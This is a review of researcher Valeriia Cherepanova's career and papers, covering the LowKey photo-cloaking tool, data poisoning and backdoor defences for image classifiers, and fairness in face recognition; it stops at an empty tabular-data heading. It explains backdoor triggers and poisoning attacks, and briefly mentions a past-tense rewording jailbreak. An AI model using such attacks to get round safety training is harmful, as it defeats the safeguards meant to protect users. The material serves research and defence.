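# Valeriia Cherepanova: research career from the University of Maryland to Amazon

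## Education, posts and collaborators

Valeriia Cherepanova is a machine learning researcher who studies how neural networks can fail when someone tampers with their data, and how they can work better for one group of people than for another. Cherepanova completed a doctorate under Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland in 2023, then joined the Responsible AI group at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Most of the early papers deal with images, especially face recognition. Papers on tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as a spreadsheet) began in 2022. Since 2024, many have dealt with large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots.

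### Education and internships

Cherepanova's curriculum vitae lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow (2013–2017), followed by a one-year master's in modelling biological complexity from University College London, awarded with distinction in 2018. Cherepanova began a doctorate in applied mathematics at the University of Maryland in August 2018 with a Dean's Fellowship, and defended it on 27 July 2023, according to Cherepanova's homepage.

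Cherepanova first worked in industry in 2016, before any of the research, as a data science intern at the software company Teradata in Moscow. During the four-month internship, Cherepanova designed a machine learning course for Teradata's engineers.

Cherepanova interned at Amazon for two summers during the doctorate, both times with teams working on Alexa, the company's voice assistant. In 2021, Cherepanova joined the Alexa Monitoring team in Bellevue, near Seattle, and built a text-processing model to find "skills", the voice apps that outside developers write for Alexa, whose privacy policies broke the rules. Cherepanova also put the model into production and added an interactive dashboard. The 2022 internship, with Alexa Entertainment in Seattle, concerned voice search on Fire TV, Amazon's television platform. Cherepanova built models that sorted Alexa's mistakes by type and others that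 predicted how popular a search would become. None of Cherepanova's published papers clearly corresponds to the work from either internship.

### The post at Amazon

Cherepanova joined AWS Responsible AI in Seattle as a postdoctoral scientist in September 2023. Cherepanova's title during both Alexa internships was "applied scientist intern".

The title "postdoctoral scientist" may well be out of date, because postdoctoral posts are usually temporary and Cherepanova probably last updated the homepage and CV in the first half of 2024. The last news item on the homepage is from 24 January 2024. Both the homepage and the CV include a preprint from February 2024, and both still list as a preprint another paper that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later that year. Newer papers give an employer but no job title. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via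 In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, December 2024) gives Cherepanova's affiliation as "Amazon AWS AI", and *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data across Sample Sizes* (Jayawardhana, Tu and colleagues, February 2025) gives it as "Amazon". No newer public statement of the post was found, so as of December 2026 the evidence for the employer is nearly two years old, and the evidence for the title is older.

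Cherepanova describes the work as research on the safety and security of language models. It covers how models handle inputs unlike their training text, how jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) succeed, whether software can detect machine-written text, and what biases the models have. Cherepanova also remains interested in tabular data and aims to move beyond the decision-tree methods that have long dominated it.

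### The basic concepts

Five ideas recur throughout these papers, and three of them are forms of attack.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. If an attacker shifts the pixel values in a photo of a face by amounts that a person would hardly notice, a face recognition network may match the photo to a stranger. Engineers train a network by calculating how to adjust its internal numbers to reduce its error, and an attacker can use much the same calculation to find pixel changes that increase the error.

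Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, someone who can add messages to a spam filter's training set might teach the filter to let through spam for one product by labelling a few hundred of its advertisements as legitimate mail. Cherepanova's doctoral dissertation, *Adversarial Robustness and Fairness in Deep Learning* (2023), distinguishes data poisoning from attacks at inference time, when the trained model is in use.

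A backdoor attack is a kind of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. For example, an attacker might paste a small coloured square into the corner of some training photos and label them all "truck". The trained model still classifies ordinary trucks and deer correctly, so its owner sees nothing wrong in testing. But it classifies a deer as a truck when the photo has the coloured square in the corner.

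Group fairness is the requirement that a model's accuracy, errors or decisions be similar across groups such as men and women. Which of those should be similar is a real choice. Cherepanova and colleagues mainly use demographic parity, which concerns decisions alone. For a yes-or-no predictor f, the rate of positive answers in each group g should equal the overall rate:

E[f(X) | G = g] = E[f(X)]

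They measure demographic parity by dividing the lower group's rate by the higher group's, so a ratio of 1 is perfect. If a model predicts a high income for 23% of women and 35% of men, the ratio is about 0.66. They also report equalized odds, which compares the groups only among people with the same true answer, such as women and men who actually have high incomes. The two measures can conflict. A model that predicted every income correctly would satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity if a larger share of men than women earned above the threshold.

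In December 2024, Cherepanova helped to organise *Red Teaming GenAI*, a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Red teaming is testing a system by acting as its adversary, in order to find flaws before others do. In describing the workshop, the organisers listed security holes, harmful or discriminatory output, breaches of privacy and copyright violations among these flaws. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion presented a poster there on whether a chatbot that refuses a request still refuses when the request is reworded in the past tense.

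### The dissertation

After an introduction and a chapter of preliminaries, the dissertation has two chapters on attacks and two on fairness, all four drawn from joint papers. The third chapter presents LowKey, a tool that alters people's photos to protect them from face recognition, and the fourth tests a defence against poisoning and backdoors. The fifth investigates the sources of bias in face identification, and the sixth examines existing methods for correcting bias. The chapters are ordered by theme rather than date, as the work in the sixth came out in February 2021, a year before the first version of the fifth.

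Three of these four chapters depend on face recognition, so Cherepanova explains it at the start. Face identification means matching a photo of an unknown person, called the probe, against a stored set of labelled photos, called the gallery. A neural network turns each photo into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the face. The system then finds the gallery vectors that form the smallest angles with the probe's vector and returns the names on those photos as candidates. Face verification instead means deciding whether two photos show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks.

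A face identification system has to recognise people who are in its gallery but were never in its training data, whereas an ordinary image classifier can only choose among the categories it was trained on. A company can therefore train the network once and add new people later just by adding their photos.

That works only if the network places different people far apart, including people it has never met. Plain classification training does not push hard enough for this, and the dissertation covers two loss functions (the error measures that training tries to reduce) that push harder. During training, the network has one reference vector for each person in the training set. Let θ be the angle between a photo's feature vector and such a reference vector; the smaller the angle, the larger its cosine. With ordinary training, the right person's cosine only has to beat everyone else's. CosFace,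 the first of the two, subtracts a fixed margin m from the right person's cosine before the comparison:

cos θ(right person) − m > cos θ(any other person)

The correct identity must now outscore the others by a set margin, so photos of the same person end up close together and apart from photos of other people. ArcFace, the other loss function, adds the margin to the angle itself. In the sixth chapter, one attempt to even out accuracy between the sexes gives women's faces a larger margin.

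Goldstein chaired the examining committee. The other members were John Dickerson, Furong Huang, Hal Daumé III and Daniel Butts. Dickerson and Huang had both written papers with Cherepanova. Goldstein was in the computer science department, but the university library files Cherepanova's dissertation under Applied Mathematics and Scientific Computation.

The Maryland dissertation does not include six of the ten papers Cherepanova had co-written by the end of 2023. Those six include both papers on tabular data, the subject Cherepanova continued most steadily at Amazon.

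### Goldstein's group and the co-authors

The first paper, *Unraveling Meta-Learning*, came out in February 2020 and appeared at ICML that year. Goldblum was first author, and Cherepanova was fifth of six and one of four marked as equal contributors. The paper is about meta-learning, which means training a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. It focuses on the internal representations of images that this training produces.

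Papers from Goldstein's group often share many of the same authors, in changing combinations. An early paper on poisoning has eight authors, all marked as equal contributors. In the dissertation's acknowledgements, Cherepanova thanks Goldstein for the freedom to explore different topics and credits Micah Goldblum with an introduction to deep learning research and support on every project.

The publication record bears that out. According to dblp's *Valeriia Cherepanova*, a bibliography page for computer science, Cherepanova had co-written sixteen papers by February 2025, counting a preprint and its published version as one. (Another index, *Valeriia Cherepanova* on csauthors.net, has a total of at least 18, but that includes the dissertation and one paper twice.) The most important co-authors are these:

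| Co-author | Joint papers | Years | Shared subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Goldstein | 13 | 2020–2025 | Meta-learning, attacks and poisoning, fairness, tabular data, language models |
| Micah Goldblum | 13 | 2020–2025 | The same range |
| John Dickerson | 4 | 2021–2023 | Face recognition and fairness |
| Jonas Geiping | 4 | 2020–2024 | Defences against poisoning, tabular data, detecting machine-written text |
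| Avi Schwarzschild | 4 | 2021–2025 | Training on unbalanced data, tabular data, detecting machine-written text, system prompts |
| Roman Levin | 3 | 2022–2025 | Tabular data, system prompts |
| James Zou | 2 | 2024 | Nonsense prompts for language models, fairness on tabular data |

(A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer gives an LLM before the user's first message.)

Machine learning papers usually list the person who did most of the work first and the senior researcher last. Cherepanova is first author on six of the sixteen papers and shares equal credit on a seventh, about tabular data, with Levin, whose name comes first. Goldstein is last on nine. Goldblum, the first author in 2020, is last on three later papers, all on tabular data, which suggests that Goldblum had come to lead that work. By February 2025 Goldblum was at Columbia University, as Jayawardhana and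 colleagues record, while Goldstein was still at Maryland.

Cherepanova continued to work with her Maryland collaborators after moving to Amazon. Four of the six papers from 2024 and early 2025 have Goldstein or Goldblum among the authors. She wrote the other two, both as first author, with Zou, who held posts at both Stanford University and AWS. One of these has no other authors. The other, on fairness, has seven authors, all with an AWS affiliation, including Michael Kearns, who was also at the University of Pennsylvania, and Nil-Jana Akpinar, who organised the red teaming workshop with Cherepanova and Zou.

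## Adversarial attacks, data poisoning and privacy, 2020 to 2021

Between November 2020 and March 2021, Cherepanova and colleagues released three papers on tampering with data. In one, ordinary users do the tampering to try to stay out of face recognition systems. The other two are about protecting a model from tampered training data.

### LowKey

Companies and government agencies often fill their facial recognition galleries with photos from social media. LowKey is a web tool that alters a photo before its owner posts it, so that the copy in the gallery no longer matches new photos of the same person. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues presented the tool in *LowKey* (2021) at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Cherepanova was the first of seven authors.

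Users can alter the photos they post but not the probe, which may come from a security camera. A face recognition system finds the face in each photo, aligns and crops it, and passes it to a feature extractor, the neural network that produces the feature vector. LowKey changes a gallery photo's pixels to move its vector far from its original position. New photos of the person still produce vectors near that position, where the closest gallery vectors now belong to other people.

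In the dissertation, Cherepanova gives the goal as finding the altered photo x′ that maximises

(1/2n) Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ] / ‖fᵢ(A(x))‖ − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

Here x is the original photo and f₁ to fₙ are n different feature extractors. A finds, aligns and crops the face, then resizes it to 112 by 112 pixels. G is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The first distance in the brackets is between the vectors of the original and altered photos, and the second is the same distance with the altered photo blurred. LPIPS estimates how different two images look by comparing their features in an image classifier, and α, which is 0.05, is the weight of the penalty for visible changes. To find x′, LowKey calculates which way to move each pixel value to increase the total, moves it a small fixed step, and repeats this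 50 times.

LowKey uses four feature extractors because nobody outside Amazon or Microsoft knows which networks those companies run. The extractors pair each of two 152-layer designs with each of two loss functions, ArcFace and CosFace. When Cherepanova and colleagues computed the image changes on a single 50-layer network, one of their other networks still ranked the right person among its 50 closest matches for 53% of probes. With all four extractors, the figure was 2.4% to 4.2% on four networks that LowKey had not used.

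The blur term is meant to counter systems that blur photos to remove the alterations. Systems that blurred photos first still identified the right person for 13% to 23% of probes without the term, compared with at most 1% with it.

The comparison tool was Fawkes, which researchers at the University of Chicago had released in 2020. It also alters photos before they are posted, but its makers designed it mainly to poison models that train on those photos. The university's computer science department reported that Fawkes was nearly 100% effective against models from Amazon, Microsoft and others. Cherepanova and colleagues objected that its makers had tested it on those services with a gallery of only 50 images.

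Their own test used photos of 530 celebrities and, for Amazon Rekognition, a million photos of other people. They altered the gallery photos of 100 celebrities and used Fawkes at its strongest setting. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of probes whose closest match is the right person. Rank-50 accuracy is the share with the right person among the 50 closest matches, which is more like how police draw up a list of suspects.

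| Service and measure | LowKey photos | Fawkes photos | Unprotected photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition, rank 1 | 0.6% | 77.5% | 93.7% |
| Amazon Rekognition, rank 50 | 2.4% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Face, rank 1 | 0.1% | 74.2% | 90.5% |

Saving the LowKey photos as JPEGs, which discards some detail, raised Amazon's rank-50 figure only to 3.8%.

Protection was much weaker on full-size photos. In a smaller test with ten people, Rekognition still ranked the right person in its top 50 matches for 32.5% of probes at LowKey's strongest setting, though Azure recognised nobody. Rekognition's rate fell to 11% when the gallery held only five photos per person. At LowKey's weakest setting it was 94.5%, compared with 98.5% for unprotected photos. People mostly post large photos, so this test is probably a better guide to real use than the table.

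LowKey also visibly changes the texture of skin and adds spots to it. When the researchers raised α to 0.08 to make the changes fainter, Amazon's rank-50 accuracy in the main test rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. They concluded that it may be impossible to fool good face recognition without visible changes. They also warned that LowKey does not always work and that a specially built system might get around it.

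### The objection that posted photos cannot be changed

Five months later, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argued that such tools cannot work in the long run. Users cannot change a photo once a company has copied it, but the company can change its model at any time, so an altered photo has to fool every future model. A better version of LowKey would protect only new photos, and the company could keep using the old ones, because a model trained on someone's face at 20 can still recognise it at 30.

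In one experiment, the second version of Fawkes fooled a face recognition model every time. But the error rate was just 6% when half of a person's photos carried the first version's alterations, which were already ineffective against that model.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested LowKey against two kinds of opponent. In each trial they altered all the gallery photos of one celebrity, left those of 529 others unaltered, and measured how often the system misidentified new photos of that person. They averaged the results across 20 people.

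The first opponent is a company that knows about LowKey. Because the tool is public, the company can run other people's photos through it and train its network to give the original and altered photos similar vectors. Before this training, LowKey and Fawkes produced error rates of 55% to 77%, against 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, people who used either tool were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The researchers also trained a detector that caught 99.8% of LowKey photos, which could put users at risk if the police took an interest in people who use such tools.

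The second opponent knows nothing about LowKey and waits for better models. LowKey worked against every conventional face recognition model in the test, including MagFace, which came out two months after it. It did badly against CLIP, a general image network that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey. CLIP's error rate was 17% on unaltered faces and 29% on people using LowKey. Training CLIP further on faces cut its error rate on unaltered faces to below 5% but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. A weighted average of the two versions' parameters had an error rate of 8% on ordinary users and 16% on LowKey users, so LowKey still roughly doubled the error rate, but most attempts at recognition succeeded.

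MagFace scored 96.6% on ordinary photos, and a company might not want to give up some of that accuracy to identify a few LowKey users. The researchers therefore ran MagFace first and used the more resistant model only when MagFace was unsure. This kept accuracy at least as high as MagFace's and still defeated LowKey's alterations.

These conditions were fairly clean, with curated photos, one protected user at a time, and faces already cropped and aligned. The pre-cropped faces helped LowKey because its alterations did not have to survive an unknown cropping step. LowKey also benefited from the assumption that users had altered all their photos. A single unaltered photo greatly reduced the protection, and most people already have some online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that only legislation can help, and that the tools may do harm by persuading cautious people to post photos they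 would otherwise have kept private.

The argument about time seems right, and it does not depend on CLIP, because one resistant model at any later date is enough to defeat the protection. Cherepanova and colleagues had warned that systems could be built specifically to defeat LowKey, but not that ordinary progress could also defeat it.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence on LowKey is mixed. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three openly available models would match an altered photo to its original. The ArcFace model matched 97.4% of LowKey photos and the VGGFace model 97.0%, but FaceNet matched only 47%. This is the hardest case for any such tool, since the searcher already has the unaltered photo. On pairs of different photos of the same person, LowKey did about as well as the researchers' stronger filters, which beat Fawkes.

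The first of those tests may also have been unfair to LowKey. The researchers cropped the photos to a central square but did not align the faces, while LowKey computes its changes for an aligned face. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) measured the effect of alignment in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. With whole photos, a standard attack prevented a match 54.8% of the time, but only 24.4% when the same altered photos went through a realistic system that aligns faces. Computing the attack through the alignment step, as LowKey does, raised the figure to 74.6%. Parlayıcı and colleagues credit LowKey with this technique and with testing against a gallery of other photos of the same person, and say that later researchers dropped both. They did not test LowKey itself, and Lagogiannis and colleagues did not try it on a commercial service, so neither paper shows how it would perform against Rekognition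 today.

Lagogiannis and colleagues also asked 630 people about altered photos. By standard measures, LowKey's photos were the closest to the originals, but people rated them among the least acceptable and preferred Instagram-style filters that changed the whole photo. This is a problem for the LPIPS term in LowKey's formula, which favors the smallest visible change.

Fawkes has aged worse. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) reports that JPEG compression and added noise weaken it, and that tools of its type are no longer reliable against commercial services, which keep changing. People had downloaded Fawkes half a million times. Its makers had been in what the University of Chicago called a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with Azure. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the last Fawkes update came out in May 2022.

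Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that these tools guarantee nothing but still defend them, comparing them to other forms of resistance by people with little power. They argue that altered photos can buy time, make mass surveillance more expensive and register a protest, so long as users know the limits. That is a reasonable case for LowKey, though much more modest than the one Cherepanova and her colleagues made in 2021, when they wrote that altered photos were "useless" for face recognition.

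### Mixup and CutMix against poisoned data

The second line of work is about defending models. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) asked whether two common training techniques also protect against poisoned data. The eight authors are listed in roughly alphabetical order, so Cherepanova's second place gives little indication of what she contributed.

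Both tricks combine training images. Mixup takes a weighted average of two images, pixel by pixel, and weights their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70% deer and 30% truck gets the label "70% deer, 30% truck". CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and weights the two labels by area. On a 32 by 32 pixel image, a pasted 16 by 16 square covers a quarter of the picture, so its label counts for a quarter.

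The researchers tested this against a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on images from one class, the target, and trained a network on the result. The attack succeeded whenever the network assigned a patched image from another class to the target class. The first paper averaged only four runs. The figures below come from *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), a longer follow-up that averaged 20.

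| Training method | Attack success, 10% of target class patched | Clean accuracy | Attack success, whole target class patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.6% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

When every image in the target class has the patch, the network can learn the patch and ignore the object. It then fails on clean images of that class, which would explain a loss of about nine points in a test with ten equal classes. Mixup does not help because it fades the patch but leaves it in every blend that contains the target class. CutMix often covers the patch, cuts it up, or pastes in a piece of the target image that lacks it. The network then has to learn what the object looks like, which restores the lost accuracy.

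In the first paper, CutMix reduced the attack's success only from 100% to 36%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The follow-up also found that CutMix reduced the success of two subtler backdoor attacks, from 60% to 10% and from 65% to 15%. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) studied networks that learn from unlabelled images. It also found low attack success with a method related to CutMix, and even better results when that method was combined with ones that remove poisoned images.

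The 2020 paper's other attack, Witches' Brew, has no visible trigger. The attacker slightly alters 1% of the training images, leaving their labels correct, so that training pushes the network toward mislabelling one chosen test image. Borgnia and colleagues also ran an adaptive version, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the alterations on a network trained with it. For comparison, they included DP-SGD, which adds random noise to each training step.

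| Defence | Success of basic attack | Success of adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| DP-SGD, weak noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, strong noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

(MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image, here by blacking out random patches, and trains on the one the network finds hardest.)

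Borgnia and colleagues claim in the paper's title that there is no loss of accuracy. This holds for CutMix against backdoors but is only partly true against Witches' Brew, where the two strongest image-based defences lowered accuracy by about five and six points, still much less than strong DP-SGD does. CutMix did better against the adaptive attack than the basic one, perhaps because an attacker cannot predict where the cut will fall. A sensible attacker would therefore use the basic attack, so 75% is the fairer figure. Each result comes from 20 runs, so small differences mean little. Borgnia and colleagues did not test an adaptive backdoor attack, so it is unclear how CutMix would do against a trigger designed to survive it.

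### DP-InstaHide and differential privacy

In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia and colleagues looked for a mathematical guarantee, because testing against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Cherepanova is third of nine authors and one of five marked as equal contributors. An earlier method, InstaHide, tried to hide private images by blending them and applying a random mask, but other researchers soon broke it. DP-InstaHide keeps the blending but replaces the mask with random noise, which makes a proof possible.

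The guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the output of a random procedure. Let M be the procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in at most one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs U,

P[M(D) ∈ U] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ U] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about whether a particular photo was in the data. δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit set by ε, and it is zero in DP-InstaHide.

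The same inequality limits poisoning. Suppose ε is 0.1, so e^ε is about 1.105, and a network trained on clean data makes the mistake an attacker wants in 2% of training runs. By changing one training image, the attacker can raise that to about 2.2% at most. With ten images, the factor applies ten times and the limit is about 5.4%. With a hundred, the calculated limit is far above 100%, so the inequality no longer restricts the attacker.

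DP-InstaHide makes each training image by averaging k photos and adding Laplace noise, a kind of random noise, to every pixel value. Each photo contributes only 1/k of the result, so it takes less noise to hide it. If σ is the scale of the noise and T the number of images made, the researchers prove that

ε ≤ T / (kσ)

For a single image made from four photos with σ = 2.5, ε is at most 0.1, compared with 0.4 without blending. For 50,000 images the bound is 5,000, which is too large to be useful. The theorem also contains a tighter expression that accounts for how rarely any one photo is used, which gives a bound of about 0.42 if the images come from 50,000 photos.

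However, that much noise would completely obscure the photos. The theorem assumes a scale on which the differences between any two photos' pixel values add up to at most 1, whereas noise of scale 2.5 is added to each value separately. In the experiments, the noise scale was at most about an eighth of a pixel's range, and at that level the formula gives an ε far too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

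The case for using the method in practice therefore rests on the experiments. The researchers found that ε predicted well which combinations of blending and noise would stop the adaptive Witches' Brew attack. They point out that differential privacy describes the worst case, which real attacks seldom reach. MaxUp with moderate noise stopped Witches' Brew entirely, although the proof covers only mixup. The proof also would not help against the harsher backdoor test, in which the attacker controls a whole class of 5,000 images.

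## Fairness and tabular data, 2021 to 2025

In February 2021, while still working on attacks, Cherepanova released a first paper on fairness. In 2024, Cherepanova and colleagues at Amazon wrote a paper on language models that combined fairness with tabular data.

### Fairness methods that did not carry over

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Vedant Nanda and colleagues tested whether training methods meant to make a model treat groups more equally still work on deep networks. Researchers had tested most of these methods on small models that cannot memorise their training data. Because a deep network can memorise the data, it may get nearly every training example right for both men and women, which leaves little unfairness in its training results for the methods to correct. Cherepanova and Nanda contributed equally to the paper.

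The face recognition experiments used photos of celebrities and measured accuracy on the training photos, on other photos of the same people (the validation set), and on photos of 1,000 people the network had never seen (the test set). Only the test set resembles real use. An ordinary 18-layer network identified 93.2% of men's test photos and 88.6% of women's. A shortage of women did not cause the gap, since women made up 56% of the people in the data and had more gallery photos each on average.

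One of the methods, the equal-loss penalty, has the network minimise

L + α · |L(men) − L(women)|

Here L is the average loss over all training photos, L(men) and L(women) are the averages for each sex, and α is the weight of the penalty. At each step, max-min training instead reduces the loss for whichever sex has the larger one. A third method raises the CosFace margin for women's faces from 0.35 to 0.75 to separate different women's faces more sharply. The table gives results for the 18-layer network. Each gap is men's accuracy minus women's, in percentage points.

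| Method | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap | Test accuracy, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 93.2% / 88.6% |
| Equal-loss penalty, α = 0.5 | −0.5 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 93.4% / 89.1% |
| Max-min training | 0.0 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 93.3% / 89.1% |
| Larger margin for women | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 92.9% / 87.3% |
| 30% of men's labels swapped | −16.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 92.4% / 89.4% |
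| 50% of men's labels swapped | −63.6 | −6.3 | 1.3 | 90.0% / 88.7% |

The penalty and max-min training removed the gap on the training photos but hardly changed it for new people. With a heavier penalty (α = 3), the test gap was only 1.2 points, but the network recognised just 7.1% of men and 5.9% of women. The larger margin was the most misleading method. On a 152-layer network, it cut the validation gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 but raised the test gap from 4.2 to 8.1, so anyone who checked only the validation photos would have picked the less fair model.

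Cherepanova and colleagues also computed the penalty on photos kept out of the recognition training, which might have helped if memorised training data were the whole problem. With α = 1, the test gap grew from 4.8 points to 6.0. They write that fairness got worse in every such case, though their own results show the gap narrowing slightly, to 4.3, at α = 0.5. They attribute the worsening to the network overfitting the penalty to the held-out photos as well.

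The second task was to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. The score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. An ordinary network had an average AUC gap between the sexes of 0.002 on the training data and 0.047 on the test data. Penalties based on equalized odds and on equal rates of positive diagnosis raised the test gap to 0.087 and 0.076, while the equal-loss penalty lowered it to 0.028. The test set has only 234 X-rays, so chance may account for some of these differences.

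The researchers also tried to remove gender information from the feature vectors by training an extra network to alter the vectors of one sex until a second network could no longer distinguish men from women. When they altered men's vectors on the 152-layer model, the test gap fell from 4.6 points to 1.8, but only because men's accuracy dropped further (94.1% to 87.7%) than women's (89.5% to 85.9%). When they altered women's vectors, the gap grew to 8.4 points.

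They also object to the idea in principle. A classifier with no information about gender must flag men and women at the same rate, even if the true rates differ. If 20% of men and 10% of women have a disease, and the classifier flags 15% of each, it must miss at least a quarter of the sick men and wrongly flag some healthy women.

### Label flipping and fairness gerrymandering

Label flipping, the crudest method, worked best on faces. It deliberately gives some training photos of the better-recognised group the wrong labels, here by swapping men's names with those of other men. With 30% of men's labels swapped, women's test accuracy rose by 0.8 points and men's fell by the same amount. On the 152-layer network, swapping half of men's labels cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 4.2 points to 1.8 and lowered men's accuracy by 1.7 points.

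Label flipping failed on the X-rays. Flipping 1% of women's labels reduced average AUC more for men (from 0.816 to 0.700) than for women (from 0.781 to 0.725), while flipping 5% hurt women more. The researchers concluded that the method was too erratic to recommend for that task.

A method that narrows one gap can widen another, a problem called fairness gerrymandering. The equal-loss penalty's best result was for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. It cut the gap between the sexes from 0.088 to 0.016, but the gaps between age groups grew. The larger margin for women's faces had a similar effect. On a separate set of photos labelled by race, it lowered accuracy by 4.6 points for Asian faces, which already had the lowest accuracy, and by 2.6 points for Indian faces. Label flipping helped Asian faces most, raising accuracy from 90.2% to 91.7%. According to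 the paper's text, it helped all four racial groups, but in the paper's results accuracy on Indian faces fell from 94.7% to 94.4%.

### Imbalance in training data and galleries

In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Steven Reich and colleagues (2022) showed that bias in face identification can depend on imbalance in the gallery as well as in the training data. The common explanation for bias in face recognition, that the training data contains too few women or people with dark skin, is therefore too simple for identification. In both the training data and the gallery, one sex may have more people or more photos per person. Cherepanova and Reich contributed equally to the paper, which appeared in 2023 at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics.

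They varied each kind of imbalance separately, using celebrity photos again. The measure was rank-1 accuracy, with all the other test photos as the gallery for each test photo. These are the results for a 152-layer network with CosFace, given as men's accuracy / women's accuracy:

| What varies | 20% male | Equal | 80% male |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in training data | 91.8% / 89.6% | 93.6% / 89.7% | 95.1% / 88.6% |
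| Photos per person in training data | 85.5% / 86.8% | 93.5% / 88.8% | 92.8% / 75.3% |
| People in gallery | 97.9% / 94.5% | 97.4% / 94.7% | 97.3% / 95.7% |
| Photos per person in gallery | 92.1% / 93.8% | 95.8% / 92.1% | 96.7% / 85.5% |
| People in both | 94.7% / 90.7% | 94.6% / 91.2% | 95.6% / 92.5% |
| Photos per person in both | 65.7% / 85.9% | 91.2% / 84.8% | 92.2% / 48.3% |

(The amount of training data differs between rows, so the fair comparison is along each row.)

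Training on equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy in any row of the table. On the people in the training data, accuracy was equal for the two sexes only when about 10% of them were men. The first few members of a group added to the training data improve accuracy for that group the most. A smaller network, MobileFaceNet, identified 88.7% of women's photos after training on men alone, 92.4% when a tenth of the people were women, and 94.0% when half were.

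The networks rarely confuse a man with a woman, so when they misidentify a woman's photo, they usually match it to another woman. Adding other women to the gallery therefore makes her harder to identify, while adding more photos of her makes it easier.

Engineers usually split one dataset at random into training and test data, so any imbalance appears in both, which can hide bias from an auditor. When 90% of the people in the training data were men, the 152-layer network's error rate on a balanced test set was 2.61 times as high for women as for men. On a test set that was also 90% male, the ratio was only 1.49, because there were few other women to confuse each woman with. If the imbalance is in the number of photos per person, the effects of imbalance in the training and test data add up, which is how accuracy for women fell to 48.3%.

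Cherepanova and colleagues advise engineers to balance the gallery as carefully as the training data and not to audit a model on data with the same imbalance it was trained on. They also warn that over-representing a group can hurt performance on that group. One reason is a common training practice that shows the network every person equally often, so the photos of people who have only a few are repeated many times. Networks trained without this practice performed better when one sex had fewer photos per person. Imbalance is not the only cause of bias, since even untrained networks with random parameters did better on men in a balanced test.

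Bansal, Cherepanova and colleagues (2021) designed MetaBalance, a training method for unbalanced data. They tested it after removing 90% of the women's photos from the training data. MetaBalance narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 8.43 points to 6.09, mostly by raising accuracy on women.

*Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (Dooley, Downing and colleagues, 2021), on which Cherepanova was tenth of 13 authors, found that people and face recognition networks have similar biases. It gave the same questions to 545 people and to six networks that the researchers had trained. In the identification task, they had to find a person among nine faces of the same gender and skin type. People were right 78.3% of the time for lighter-skinned men and 55.5% for darker-skinned women, while the networks were right 94.7% and 89.9% of the time. Dooley and colleagues call the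 biases comparable in size because they measured them in odds. The odds of a correct answer were 1.97 times as high for male faces as for female faces among people, and 1.76 times as high among the networks. In percentage points, the human gap is much larger. The participants were ordinary internet users, so the result may not apply to police officers or trained examiners. The later imbalance paper reused these answers and found that people and networks both have more trouble with women, but with different women.

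### Tabular data

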